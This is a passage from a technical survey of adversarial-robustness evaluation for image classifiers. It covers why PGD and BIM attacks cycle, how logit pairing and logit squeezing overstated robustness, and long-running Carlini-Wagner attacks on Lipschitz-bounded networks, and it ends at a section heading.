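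Most pixels get stuck at the edge of the box. If a pixel has reached +ε and its gradient is still positive, the next step pushes it past the edge and clipping puts it back. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, measured the share of pixel values at the edge during a seven-step attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. It was 31.7% after one step, 74.5% after three and 86.9% after seven. Accuracy fell from 65.5% after the first step to 43.2% after the seventh, and the last step accounted for only 0.24 points of that drop.

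The pixels that are not stuck tend to overshoot a peak in the loss and swing back and forth across it. When every free pixel does this and every other pixel is at the edge of the box, the attack has a cycle of length two. Doldo and colleagues often saw cycles of this length. They also saw cycles of four or more steps, much more often on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet. They found no cycles in the interior of the box.

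In one of their examples, an attack on the Carmon2019 model entered a cycle of length two, and the cosine similarity between the gradient's signs at successive steps settled near 0.7. For two lists of plus and minus signs, cosine similarity is the share of positions that agree minus the share that disagree, so about 85% of the signs stayed the same and 15% flipped. A pixel whose sign stays the same must be stuck at a limit, or it would keep moving and the attack would not return to its earlier point. Only about 15% of the pixels were therefore swinging back and forth. The 85% that were stuck is close to the 87% that Yang and colleagues counted on a different network after only seven steps.

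Seven steps are evidently enough to move most pixels to the edge, but the cycle may begin much later. Doldo and colleagues plotted two attacks on the Carmon2019 model in which it began after 845 and 934 steps. Hundreds of pixels are still free at that stage, and whenever one changes direction, the gradient for the others changes slightly. The attack repeats itself only once all these pixels move in a pattern that repeats as a whole.

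### A two-pixel image that the attack never fools

Doldo and colleagues illustrate a cycle with an image whose nearest adversarial example lies outside the box. The attack steps to one side of that example, then to the other, and clipping returns it to the edge of the box each time. The attack should fail here, because the model is robust on that image. But it can also cycle this way when the box contains an adversarial example.

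Consider an image with two pixels, changed by δ₁ and δ₂, and a budget of ε = 1. Let the loss be

L = δ₁ − (δ₂ − 0.1)²

and suppose that the model errs when L exceeds 0.9975. The highest loss in the box is 1, at the point (1, 0.1), so an adversarial example exists. The gradient is (1, 0.2 − 2δ₂). The first pixel should always go up, and the second should move towards 0.1. The attack starts at (0, 0).

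| Step size α | Points visited after the start | Highest loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4), (0.8, 0), (1, 0.4), (1, 0), (1, 0.4), … | 0.99 | never succeeds |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0), (0.6, 0.2), (0.8, 0), (1, 0.2), (1, 0), (1, 0.2), … | 0.99 | never succeeds |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1), …, (1, 0.1) | 1 | succeeds at step 10 |

With α = 0.4, the second pixel jumps back and forth over the peak at 0.1. Once the first pixel reaches its limit, the attack alternates between (1, 0) and (1, 0.4). With α = 0.2, it alternates between (1, 0) and (1, 0.2). With α = 0.1, the second pixel lands on the peak at the first step, its gradient becomes zero, and it stays there while the first pixel increases.

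For the two larger step sizes, accuracy on this image is 100% whether the attack runs for ten steps, a thousand or a million. Best-so-far and last-iterate accuracy agree, so the scoring method doesn't explain the result, and the attack easily covers the distance to the edge. At α = 0.2, the loss doesn't reveal the cycle either, because it is exactly 0.99 at both points. An evaluator who checked whether the loss was still rising would conclude that the attack had converged.

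Searching more thoroughly with the same step sizes would not help. At either of the larger step sizes, each pixel has eleven possible values, which gives 121 perturbations, none of which fools the model. The model errs only if δ₂ is between 0.05 and 0.15, and the nearest values the second pixel can take are 0 and 0.2. Starting from the clean image, every fixed step size below 0.15 eventually succeeds and every larger one fails. The step size of ε/4 used in the twelve-model experiment would also fail.

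This example is deliberately hard for the attack. The adversarial region takes up only about one part in 24,000 of the box. A real image has thousands of pixels, so an attack that misses the best value of one pixel can usually make up for it by changing others. The example proves only that an attack can cycle even when the box contains an adversarial example.

### Momentum, changing steps and randomness

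The proof relies on the current perturbation alone determining the next one, and several common variations on BIM remove that property.

An attack that uses momentum moves along a running average of past gradients, so it can visit the same perturbation twice with different averages and leave in different directions. An attack that changes its step size can return to a point and then take a step of a different size, and the new step sizes let it reach pixel values it could not reach before. If the defence is randomised, the gradient at a given point varies from one visit to the next.

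The argument also holds for PGD, which starts at a random point but is then as deterministic as BIM. Some pixel values are now measured from the starting point and others from the edges, so at α = ε/4 there can be up to 17 of them, compared with nine for BIM. The number is still finite, so each run must end in a cycle. But the next restart begins from a different set of values. In the two-pixel example with α = 0.2, half of all random starts give the second pixel a set of values that includes one between 0.05 and 0.15, so half of all restarts succeed.

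Halving the step size once the cycle has begun also works there, because a step of 0.1 from either (1, 0) or (1, 0.2) leads straight to the peak. Auto-PGD is an attack with momentum and adaptive steps. Its designers credited its strength partly to avoiding cycles, but Doldo and colleagues dispute that it is the stronger attack.

Another option is to drop the sign function. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that the sign function allows only eight directions of movement in two dimensions. If the attack instead moves by 0.2 times the gradient, the second pixel's distance from 0.1 shrinks by 40% at each step, and the attack on the two-pixel image succeeds at step 5.

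On real networks, however, Yang and colleagues found that using the raw gradient instead of its sign weakened their seven-step attack, leaving accuracy at 44.5% rather than 43.2%. They attribute this to clipping, which discards the information in the gradient's size whenever a pixel reaches the edge of the box. Their own method keeps a running total that can leave the box and clips only the copy that goes to the model. It lowered accuracy to 42.9%, 0.3 points below the result with sign steps.

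### Cycles on images that AutoAttack fooled

The CIFAR results show that real attacks also get stuck in boxes that contain adversarial examples. For the WRN-70-16 model, RobustBench lists an accuracy of 42.67% under AutoAttack, against 48.19% for BIM. Both figures use the same 10,000 test images, so AutoAttack fooled the model on at least 552 images where BIM had failed. Raising BIM's step limit from 500 to 1,000 left the total number of steps unchanged up to rounding, so practically all of its failed attacks on this model had entered a cycle by step 500, including those on about 550 images with an adversarial example in the box.

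The accuracy curve for this model was at least 5.5 points too high, even though it was perfectly flat for at least 500 steps. The proof guarantees that running more steps would have changed the result on almost no images.

The step size probably accounts for only a small part of that. Doldo and colleagues tried a version of the attack that jumps to a random point whenever it detects a cycle, with 500 steps in total. Given how soon the attack usually cycles on this model, that allows about a dozen restarts per image, which would almost certainly solve the two-pixel example. Here the restarts lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, or 34 images. Most of the other 500 or so adversarial examples must be hard for this attack to reach from a random start, whatever the offset of the grid. AutoAttack also runs attacks aimed at particular wrong classes. These are a likely source of the rest, since Qin and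 colleagues gained several points that way on one of their networks.

The gap between BIM and AutoAttack across the twelve models varied by dataset. It was 3.9 to 6.2 points on CIFAR-100 and, based on RobustBench's figures, 1.5 to 3.0 points on CIFAR-10. On four of the five ImageNet models, the gap was no more than a point.

Doldo and colleagues suggest that a fixed-step attack may give tighter estimates on larger images, but the ImageNet budget was also half as large, which leaves less room for one attack to do better than another. The ImageNet comparison is also rougher. RobustBench scores these models on 5,000 images, with a standard error of about 0.7 points, while Doldo and colleagues, judging by their step counts, used all 50,000 validation images. On two models, accuracy under BIM was 0.3 points lower than under AutoAttack, but clean accuracy was also lower in their sample, by 0.5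 and 0.7 points.

The exception on ImageNet is MixedNUTS, with 67.5% accuracy under BIM and 58.5% under AutoAttack. The model, introduced in *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), mixes the outputs of an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one. It first converts the ordinary classifier's output into an all-or-nothing vote for its top class. A small change to the image normally doesn't change this vote, so the vote's gradient is zero and gives an attacker no information.

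Bai and colleagues gave attackers a smooth substitute for the gradient, which they also built into the version on RobustBench. Leaving out one part of the substitute weakened the attack on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under their adapted AutoAttack rose from 41.8% to 43.0%, and the component that uses no gradients found 12 vulnerable images that the others had missed. Following a substitute gradient does not always raise the real loss, which may be why BIM did so badly on the ImageNet model. It can't be the full explanation, because the gradient attacks in Bai and colleagues' own evaluation used the same kind of substitute.

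Of the five ImageNet models, MixedNUTS had the earliest cycles, with a median of 72 steps, and by far the largest gap. ViT-B-ConvStem had the latest cycles, at 578 steps, and a gap of 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the attack cycled after 33 steps on one model and 442 on another, with gaps of 3.0 and 2.5 points. An early cycle therefore shows only that this attack will find no more adversarial examples with this step size and starting point, not that the remaining images are safe.

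The two CIFAR-100 models that hardly cycled share a design. Like MixedNUTS, *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) mixes an ordinary classifier with a robust one, but it uses a third network to set the proportions for each input. Doldo and colleagues don't say why the attack kept moving. It may be that the proportions change as the attack alters the image, which keeps changing the signs of the gradient. MixedNUTS has fixed proportions and cycled early, which fits this explanation, but three models are weak evidence.

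On these two models, a longer attack could still have fooled more images. The second 500 steps fooled nine more on one model and eight more on the other. On the first model, AutoAttack fooled 621 more images than BIM did. Even if BIM had kept fooling nine more images every 500 steps, it would have needed another 34,500 steps per image to catch up.

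## Logit pairing and logit squeezing: robustness that more steps and restarts removed

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed three penalties on a classifier's raw outputs. The first appeared to raise accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 3.9% to 27.9%, and the other two did not need adversarial examples in training. When other researchers ran the attacks with more and larger steps and from many starting points, these two lost nearly all their apparent robustness, while the first kept some of its robustness on small images.

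### Three penalties on the logits

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "cat" is 2 higher than the logit for "dog", the probability of "cat" is e² (about 7.4) times that of "dog".

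Kannan and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Write f(x) for the list of logits that the network gives an image x, and λ for the weight of the penalty:

- Adversarial logit pairing adds λ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖², where x′ is an adversarial version of x.
- Clean logit pairing adds the same term, but x′ is another clean training image chosen at random.
- Logit squeezing adds λ‖f(x)‖, the overall size of the logits.

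Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give an image and its attacked version the same logits, not just the same label. It takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to run an attack at every training step. Clean logit pairing, which pairs random unattacked images, began as a control experiment to measure how much of the benefit came from pairing an image with its own adversarial version. It worked surprisingly well. Two random images usually belong to different classes, so there is no reason for their logits to match, and Kannan and colleagues guessed that the penalty worked by keeping the logits small. They then tried logit squeezing, which penalises large logits directly. With Gaussian noise added to the training images, a logit-squeezed network kept 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under 40 steps of PGD, against 93.2% for an adversarially trained one.

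Small logits do not make a network robust by themselves. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, give a formula from which this follows. If the logits were linear in the pixels, the smallest L∞ change that could turn the correct class y into another class k would be

ε_L = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

where z_y and z_k are the two logits. Dividing every logit by ten divides the top and the bottom of the fraction by ten, so ε_L stays the same, and so does every prediction. A penalty on the logits can help only if the gradients shrink by more than the gap between the logits does.

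Shafahi and colleagues found that this happens when training also includes Gaussian noise. On MNIST, accuracy under 40-step PGD was about 11% with noise alone, zero with squeezing alone and up to 79% with both. But they measured the gaps and gradients at clean images. A network can have small gradients close to each clean image and large ones further out, in which case ε_L is large but the network is still easy to fool.

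### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues used a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale and at most ten steps, each of size up to 2. Their attacks targeted either a random wrong class or the least likely class, and they reported the lowest accuracy under any attack. An Inception V3 network trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images had 3.9% accuracy, and adversarial logit pairing raised this to 27.9%. They noted that they had no certificate and that someone might develop better attacks.

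They also released some trained networks and code for an attack that ran for 20 steps by default. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, raised the number of steps to 100 and found that accuracy dropped significantly, though they don't give the figure. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps, stopping earlier if it converged. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the randomly chosen target class on 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

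This was ordinary PGD, mainly run for longer. Accuracy was still falling at 20 steps, where the default attack stopped. The penalty had slowed the attack without making the network much harder to fool. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss at each step for one image. The attack succeeded on both the defended network and an undefended one, but needed more steps on the defended one. They report that this was generally true of the other images.

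In private correspondence summarised by Engstrom and colleagues, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that the figures in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released. The 27.9% and the 0.6% therefore describe different networks, and the architectures differ too, since the 27.9% is for Inception V3 and the 0.6% is for a residual network. Kannan and colleagues claimed 30.2% for the one residual network in their paper.

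Mosbach and colleagues point out another mismatch. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend combining the pairing penalty with adversarial training, but the released network learned its labels from clean images only. Adversarial images entered its training only through the penalty.

Mosbach and colleagues' experiments on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset, give some idea of how much this matters. They used the same budget of 16 and random target classes. The first attack in the table took ten steps of size 2, and the other two took 400 steps of size 4.

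| Network | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by Kannan and colleagues, pairing on clean training | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial training, with pairing | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Half adversarial training, no pairing | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |

The released network had the highest accuracy under the short attack and the lowest under the long one. The recommended combination lost about half its accuracy but remained more accurate than adversarial training without the penalty. Nobody outside the original group could test the unreleased ImageNet networks. If they behaved similarly, the reported 27.9% was much too high, though their accuracy under attack may still have been above 0.6%.

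Engstrom and colleagues suspected that the training attacks were partly to blame. During training, Kannan and colleagues also pushed each image towards a chosen wrong class, rather than searching for the perturbation with the highest loss. Mosbach and colleagues tested this by letting the training attack move towards any wrong class. Accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 13.5% to 20.1% with pairing, and from 9.4% to 17.9% without it. But with pairing, accuracy on clean images fell from 45.2% to 37.4%.

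### A logit-squeezed network after 1,000 steps

Shafahi and colleagues applied logit squeezing much more aggressively than Kannan and colleagues had. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with strong Gaussian noise and a large penalty, and it classified 90.5% of clean images correctly. They then attacked it with a budget of 8 and an increasing number of PGD steps. They used the gap between logits as the attack's loss instead of cross-entropy because it had given lower accuracy at 20 steps. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

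| PGD steps | Accuracy | Points lost per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% | – |
| 40 | 45.33% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 42.36% | 2.2 |
| 400 | 41.58% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 40.94% | 0.5 |

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the network "remains resistant" and that more steps do not greatly affect it. On a linear axis, the curve looks flat after 100 steps. But the network lost about as much accuracy per doubling of steps between 400 and 1,000 steps as it did between 100 and 400, so its accuracy was still falling slowly.

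Which defence is more accurate also depends on the number of attack steps. Shafahi and colleagues compare their logit-squeezed network with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. After one step, the logit-squeezed network had an accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 55.6% for the adversarially trained network. After 20 steps, the accuracies were 49.7% and 46.9%. At 1,000 steps the logit-squeezed network had fallen to 40.9%, whereas the strongest attack that Qin and colleagues ran on the adversarially trained network left it at 44.5%. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their network is less robust under strong attacks, but still recommend it because it is accurate on clean images and takes much less computation to train.

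They made three further checks, none of which could rule out gradient masking. They tried up to nine restarts, and accuracy fell from 52.3% to 49.9%, with no change between the eighth and the ninth. These attacks used the cross-entropy loss, and the starting figure matches their 20-step result. A single 40-step run on the gap between logits had already lowered accuracy further, to 45.3%. They do not report an attack that combines 1,000 steps with restarts.

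They also raised the perturbation budget, because an attack with no limit should always succeed. Accuracy fell to 14.5% at a budget of 50, 2.1% at 100 and zero at 255. This test would have revealed a complete failure of the gradients, but might not reveal a partial one. A budget of 128 is enough to turn every image into the same grey square, so an attack can do well at that budget while missing most of the adversarial examples within a budget of 8.

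Lastly, they plotted the loss around eight images and found smooth surfaces without obvious traps.

### Larger steps and 10,000 restarts

Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing because Kannan and colleagues had released none. They searched over combinations of step size and number of steps, then added restarts. Each accuracy below comes from 1,000 random test images.

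On MNIST the budget was 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. The default attack took 40 steps of 2.55, and the tuned attack took 200 steps of 50, with up to 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 16. The default attack took 10 steps of 2, and the tuned attack took 400 steps of 4, with up to 100 restarts.

| Network | Default attack | Tuned attack, one run | Tuned attack, all restarts |
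|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
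| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The adversarially trained networks serve as controls. On CIFAR-10 the tuned attack halved the control's accuracy, so part of the logit-squeezed network's fall from 27.0% to 7.0% is not specific to logit squeezing. The default attack also moved pixels too little there, since ten steps of 2 cover only 20 in a box 32 wide, which is not enough for about three pixels in eight. Restarts separate the two networks more clearly, because they took less than a percentage point from the control's accuracy but removed three quarters of the logit-squeezed network's remaining accuracy. Under the default attack, logit squeezing had looked far better than adversarial training.

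On MNIST, tuning the attack lowered the control's accuracy by 2.5 points and the logit-squeezed network's by 31.6. The attack's reach does not explain this difference, because most MNIST pixels are black or white and can move in only one direction, by at most 76.5, while 40 steps of 2.55 can cover 102.

A larger step probably helps because it can carry the attack over a dip in the loss. Suppose an attack changes a single pixel, starting at 0 with a budget of 1. The loss rises until the pixel reaches 0.1, falls until 0.3, and then rises to a much higher value at 1, where the model makes a mistake. With steps of 0.04, the attack reaches 0.12, turns back, and keeps alternating between 0.08 and 0.12. With steps of 0.4, it lands at 0.4, beyond the dip, and continues to 1.

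Restarts are another way to get past the same dip. If the loss also rises steadily from −1 to 0.1, the small-step attack succeeds from any start above 0.3, which is 35% of random starts. On a real image the share of good starts can be far smaller. For one of the networks trained with clean logit pairing, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on each of several images. On some images only a good starting point led to a high loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found that final losses fell within narrow ranges.

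The best step size depends on the network and the image. This one-pixel example needs a large step, but for the two-pixel image that made BIM cycle, only steps below 0.15 worked from the clean image. An evaluator can't tell in advance which case applies, which is why it helps to try a grid of step sizes. Mosbach and colleagues' grid also varied the number of steps, so it covered cases where a small step size needs more iterations.

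On MNIST, the full attack takes up to two million gradient steps per image, compared with 40 for the default. That computation might be better used on another kind of attack.

### Pictures of the loss and attacks without gradients

Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images along two random directions. For clean logit pairing on MNIST, they found many local maxima, which is consistent with short attacks failing. Their plot for adversarial logit pairing on MNIST also looks suspicious, with a local maximum at the clean image itself, but that network withstood 10,000 restarts. For logit squeezing on CIFAR-10, only some of the images had visible local maxima, although the network was vulnerable on nearly all of them.

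Such pictures are weak evidence in either direction, and that includes the smooth surfaces Shafahi and colleagues found. A plot covers a two-dimensional slice of a box with 3,072 dimensions. If the gradient is spread evenly over those dimensions, moving along a random pattern of plus and minus signs typically changes a linear loss by about 2% as much as moving along the gradient's signs. Shafahi and colleagues also plotted the loss along the gradient's direction and a random one, and it changed a great deal along the first and hardly at all along the second. That shows the gradient was informative at the clean image, but an attack needs informative gradients along its whole path.

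Mosbach and colleagues tested SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its value at randomly chosen nearby points. A single run left the logit-squeezed networks with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST and 13.6% on CIFAR-10. These accuracies were lower than under the default PGD attack but far above the 5.0% and 1.7% left by the strongest PGD attack. SPSA can get stuck at the same local maxima as PGD because it also takes small steps on the same loss surface, using an estimate of the gradient. It helps more against a defence whose gradients are missing or wrong.

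*Square Attack* (2019) reports a very different result on the same released networks, using a new attack that makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. One run of up to 20,000 queries to the classifier reduced the accuracy of the logit-squeezed networks to 2.6% on MNIST and 7.2% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure is lower than the 5.0% reached by PGD with 10,000 restarts, so even that many restarts had overestimated the network's robustness.

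Two other gradient-free attacks did much worse on the MNIST network, leaving accuracy at 37.3% and 65.7%, so neither SPSA's result nor that of the squares was typical of such attacks. Changing a whole patch at once can move many pixels a long way, which may be why the squares got past the local maxima. An evaluator whose only gradient-free attack was SPSA would have seen it give roughly the same result as a gradient attack, suggesting that the MNIST network was at least moderately robust.

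### Whether the 40.9% would hold

Mosbach and colleagues tested different networks from the one Shafahi and colleagues tested. On CIFAR-10 they used a much smaller residual network, trained it for about 39,000 updates instead of 160,000, chose a different penalty weight and attacked it with twice the budget. Its clean accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 90.5% for Shafahi and colleagues' network. The 1.7% therefore does not refute the 40.9% that Shafahi and colleagues reported, and no one appears to have published a stronger attack on their network.

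The closest later work concerns label smoothing, the other method in Shafahi and colleagues' paper. Label smoothing changes the training target, which normally gives the correct class a probability of 1. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a very strong version with ten classes, in which the correct class gets 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. To match these targets exactly, a network must make the correct logit ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75, higher than each of the others. This squeezes the logits, as Shafahi and colleagues' penalty does. Fu and colleagues found that the logits ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 under ordinary training.

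They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 this way and attacked it with a budget of 8/255, using an adversarially trained network as the control. They set the PGD step size to 2ε divided by the number of steps.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.2% | 51.1% |
| 18 restarts, different target classes | 25.0% | 50.3% |
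| 20 restarts from diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.1% |

The label-smoothed network's accuracy rose between 10 and 20 steps, possibly because the steps became smaller as their number grew. Fu and colleagues suggest that larger steps are better at escaping from a wrong direction. Accuracy changed little between 20 and 40 steps, but it was still more than 70 points too high. The attack in the last row ran for only 20 steps per restart, but it chose starting points at which the network's logits differed widely. With 20 such starts it fooled the network on practically every image and lowered the control's accuracy by about two points, so the choice of starting points can evidently matter more than their number.

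Fu and colleagues added no Gaussian noise, so their method isn't the recipe of Shafahi and colleagues either. Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021) conclude in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness* that combining label smoothing with noise does not make a network more robust. They report that the measured performance of some falsely robust networks fell by up to 32% under their evaluation. According to Li's personal reading notes, *Adversarial Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2020), Shafahi and colleagues withdrew their paper from ICLR 2019 after reviewers gave evidence of possible gradient masking. Li thought the reviewers were unfair.

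The 40.9% is probably too high, though by an unknown amount, because the curve was still falling and the accuracy of closely related networks collapsed once the attack changed its starting points. The same doubt applies to a CIFAR-100 network from the same paper, whose accuracy fell from 30.9% at 20 steps to 26.0% at 200. An adversarially trained network lost only 0.6 points over that range but ended at 16.5%, so logit squeezing was still 9.5 points ahead when the test stopped.

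### What adversarial logit pairing kept

Adversarial logit pairing did better on small images than the two penalties that take little compute. On MNIST, a network trained with pairing but otherwise only on clean images kept 88.9% accuracy under Mosbach and colleagues' strongest attack. The adversarially trained control kept 88.0%, a difference of nine images out of 1,000. Adding the pairing penalty to full adversarial training lowered accuracy under the strongest attack to 85.7%, although the combination had been more accurate than adversarial training alone under the default attack. On CIFAR-10, pairing with clean training kept 10.7%, four points more than the control.

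A likely reason is that this penalty uses adversarial examples. At every training step, the developer attacks the network and pushes its logits on the attacked image back towards those on the clean one, much as in adversarial training. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing don't use adversarial examples in training. Mosbach and colleagues still leave open whether the gain over adversarial training alone is real robustness or another distortion of the loss.

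Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, argue that much of the benefit of logit pairing comes from small logits. Scaling all the logits by a factor γ scales the pairing penalty by γ². Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the logits, even if the network does not treat clean and attacked images more alike. On CIFAR-10 the variance of the logits was 4.02 with pairing and 8.31 without it. Adding logit squeezing to ordinary adversarial training recovered slightly more than half of the gain from pairing.

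They measured that gain with ten steps of PGD, an attack known to overestimate the robustness of logit squeezing. Part of the recovered gain may be gradient masking, and if so, part of the original gain may be too. However, Summers and Dinneen report that adversarial logit pairing remained more robust on small datasets in attacks of up to 1,000 steps. Mosbach and colleagues' attack is the harder test on MNIST. Going from the default to 200 larger steps lowered the accuracy of adversarial logit pairing by 2.2 points, and the restarts then lowered it by another 4.9.

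## Attacks of up to a million iterations on two kinds of classifier

In *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, Qian and Wegman (2018) ran an attack for up to a million iterations on an adversarially trained network and on a network of their own, whose outputs cannot change by more than its inputs do. The adversarially trained network's accuracy kept falling and ended at 7.6%, while their own network's accuracy settled at 20.1% by 10,000 iterations. They concluded that adversarial training alone mainly makes adversarial examples harder to find. That was largely true of the adversarially trained network they attacked, but its developers had trained it to resist a different kind of perturbation.

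### The Carlini-Wagner attack

BIM looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. The attack that Qian and Wegman used looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed versions of it for several norms. The L2 version, when any wrong class counts as a success, minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − z_k, 0)

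where z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_k the largest logit of any wrong class, and c a positive weight. While the model is right, the second term pushes the image towards an error. Once the model errs, that term is zero and the attack only tries to make the perturbation smaller.

Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as (tanh w + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, so the attack can change w freely without clipping. It updates w with the Adam optimiser. The attack never fools the model if c is too small, and the perturbation is larger than necessary if c is too large, so the attack tries a series of values, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success.

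To calculate accuracy, Qian and Wegman set a limit on the L2 norm of the perturbation and count an image as lost if the attack finds an adversarial example within that limit. An attack can fool the model early but need thousands more iterations to get under the limit. For one image of a zero, the attack on the adversarially trained network found a perturbation of norm 4.4 within 1,000 iterations and one of norm 2.1 within 10,000. With a limit of 3, that image counts as lost after 10,000 iterations but not after 1,000.

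Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 iterations for each value of c, although they found that 1,000 were nearly always enough on undefended networks. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports perturbations of comparable size after as few as 100 iterations of its own L2 attack. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of a test's strength unless the reader also knows which attack was used.

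### Accuracy from 100 to a million iterations

On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit was 3, so an attacker could turn nine pixels from black to white. The adversarially trained network came from Mądry and colleagues. Qian and Wegman also tested an ordinary network and a version of their own network with adversarial training added.

| Maximum iterations | Adversarially trained | Nonexpansive | Nonexpansive, adversarially trained | Ordinary |
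|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.5% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 91.7% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 70.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 16.0% | 20.1% | 24.4% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 9.8% | 20.1% | 24.4% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6% | 20.1% | 24.4% | 0% |

After 100 iterations even the ordinary network had an accuracy of 70.2%, so the attack had barely started. At 1,000 iterations the adversarially trained network was 31 points ahead of the nonexpansive one, but it was 4 points behind at 10,000 and 12.5 points behind at a million. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 iterations, which had been enough on undefended networks, would have ranked the two defences in the wrong order for this attack.

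The adversarially trained network's accuracy never reached a plateau. It fell 2.2 points between 100,000 and a million iterations, or about 0.7 points per doubling. A check that doubles the number of steps could easily miss a drop that small.

On CIFAR-10 the limit was 1.5, three times the L2 budget that RobustBench uses.

| Maximum iterations | Adversarially trained | Nonexpansive | Nonexpansive, adversarially trained | Ordinary |
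|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1% | 79.2% | 77.2% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 13.9% | 10.2% | 20.8% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 10.1% | 20.4% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 10.1% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Ten runs of 1,000 | 8.7% | 10.1% | 20.4% | 0% |
| 100,000 | not reported | 10.1% | 20.4% | 0% |

The ranking reverses here too, between 100 and 1,000 iterations, but the nonexpansive network leads by only 1.1 points at 10,000 iterations, and its accuracy on clean images is 7.9 points lower. Only the network that combines the two methods is well ahead.

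### How a Lipschitz bound gives a certificate

A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

A function with L = 1 is called nonexpansive, because its output moves no farther than its input. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain how developers build networks with a known L. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any input. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

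Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but the product of their layers' constants is usually so large that the resulting guarantee is tiny. Qian and Wegman divide each weight matrix by an upper bound on its largest singular value, so every layer, and any chain of layers, has a constant of at most 1.

The certificate comes from the confidence gap, g, which is the largest logit minus the second largest. Each logit in the network is a separate nonexpansive function of the image, so if an attacker moves the image by a distance r, no logit can change by more than r. At worst, the top logit falls by r and another rises by r, which narrows the gap by 2r. The prediction therefore cannot change while r is less than g/2.

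More recent work usually bounds the whole list of logits at once. If the top logit falls by a and another rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ (Lr)², so a + b is at most √2 · Lr. The certified radius is then g/(√2 · L).

A large gap is not evidence of robustness without the bound. When Qian and Wegman trained an MNIST network without limiting its weights, the average gap was 68.3, but accuracy was zero after 1,000 attack iterations.

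The bound is also useless without a gap, since a network can be nonexpansive and still give every image the same logits. Qian and Wegman therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards large gaps. They also changed layers that bring different images closer together than necessary. ReLU, for example, turns all negative numbers into zero, so they used a version that keeps the negative part as a second output. Removing the extra loss term lowered accuracy after 1,000 iterations from 20.3% to 8.9%, and using ordinary ReLU instead lowered it to 15.1%.

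### How much of the 20.1% is certified

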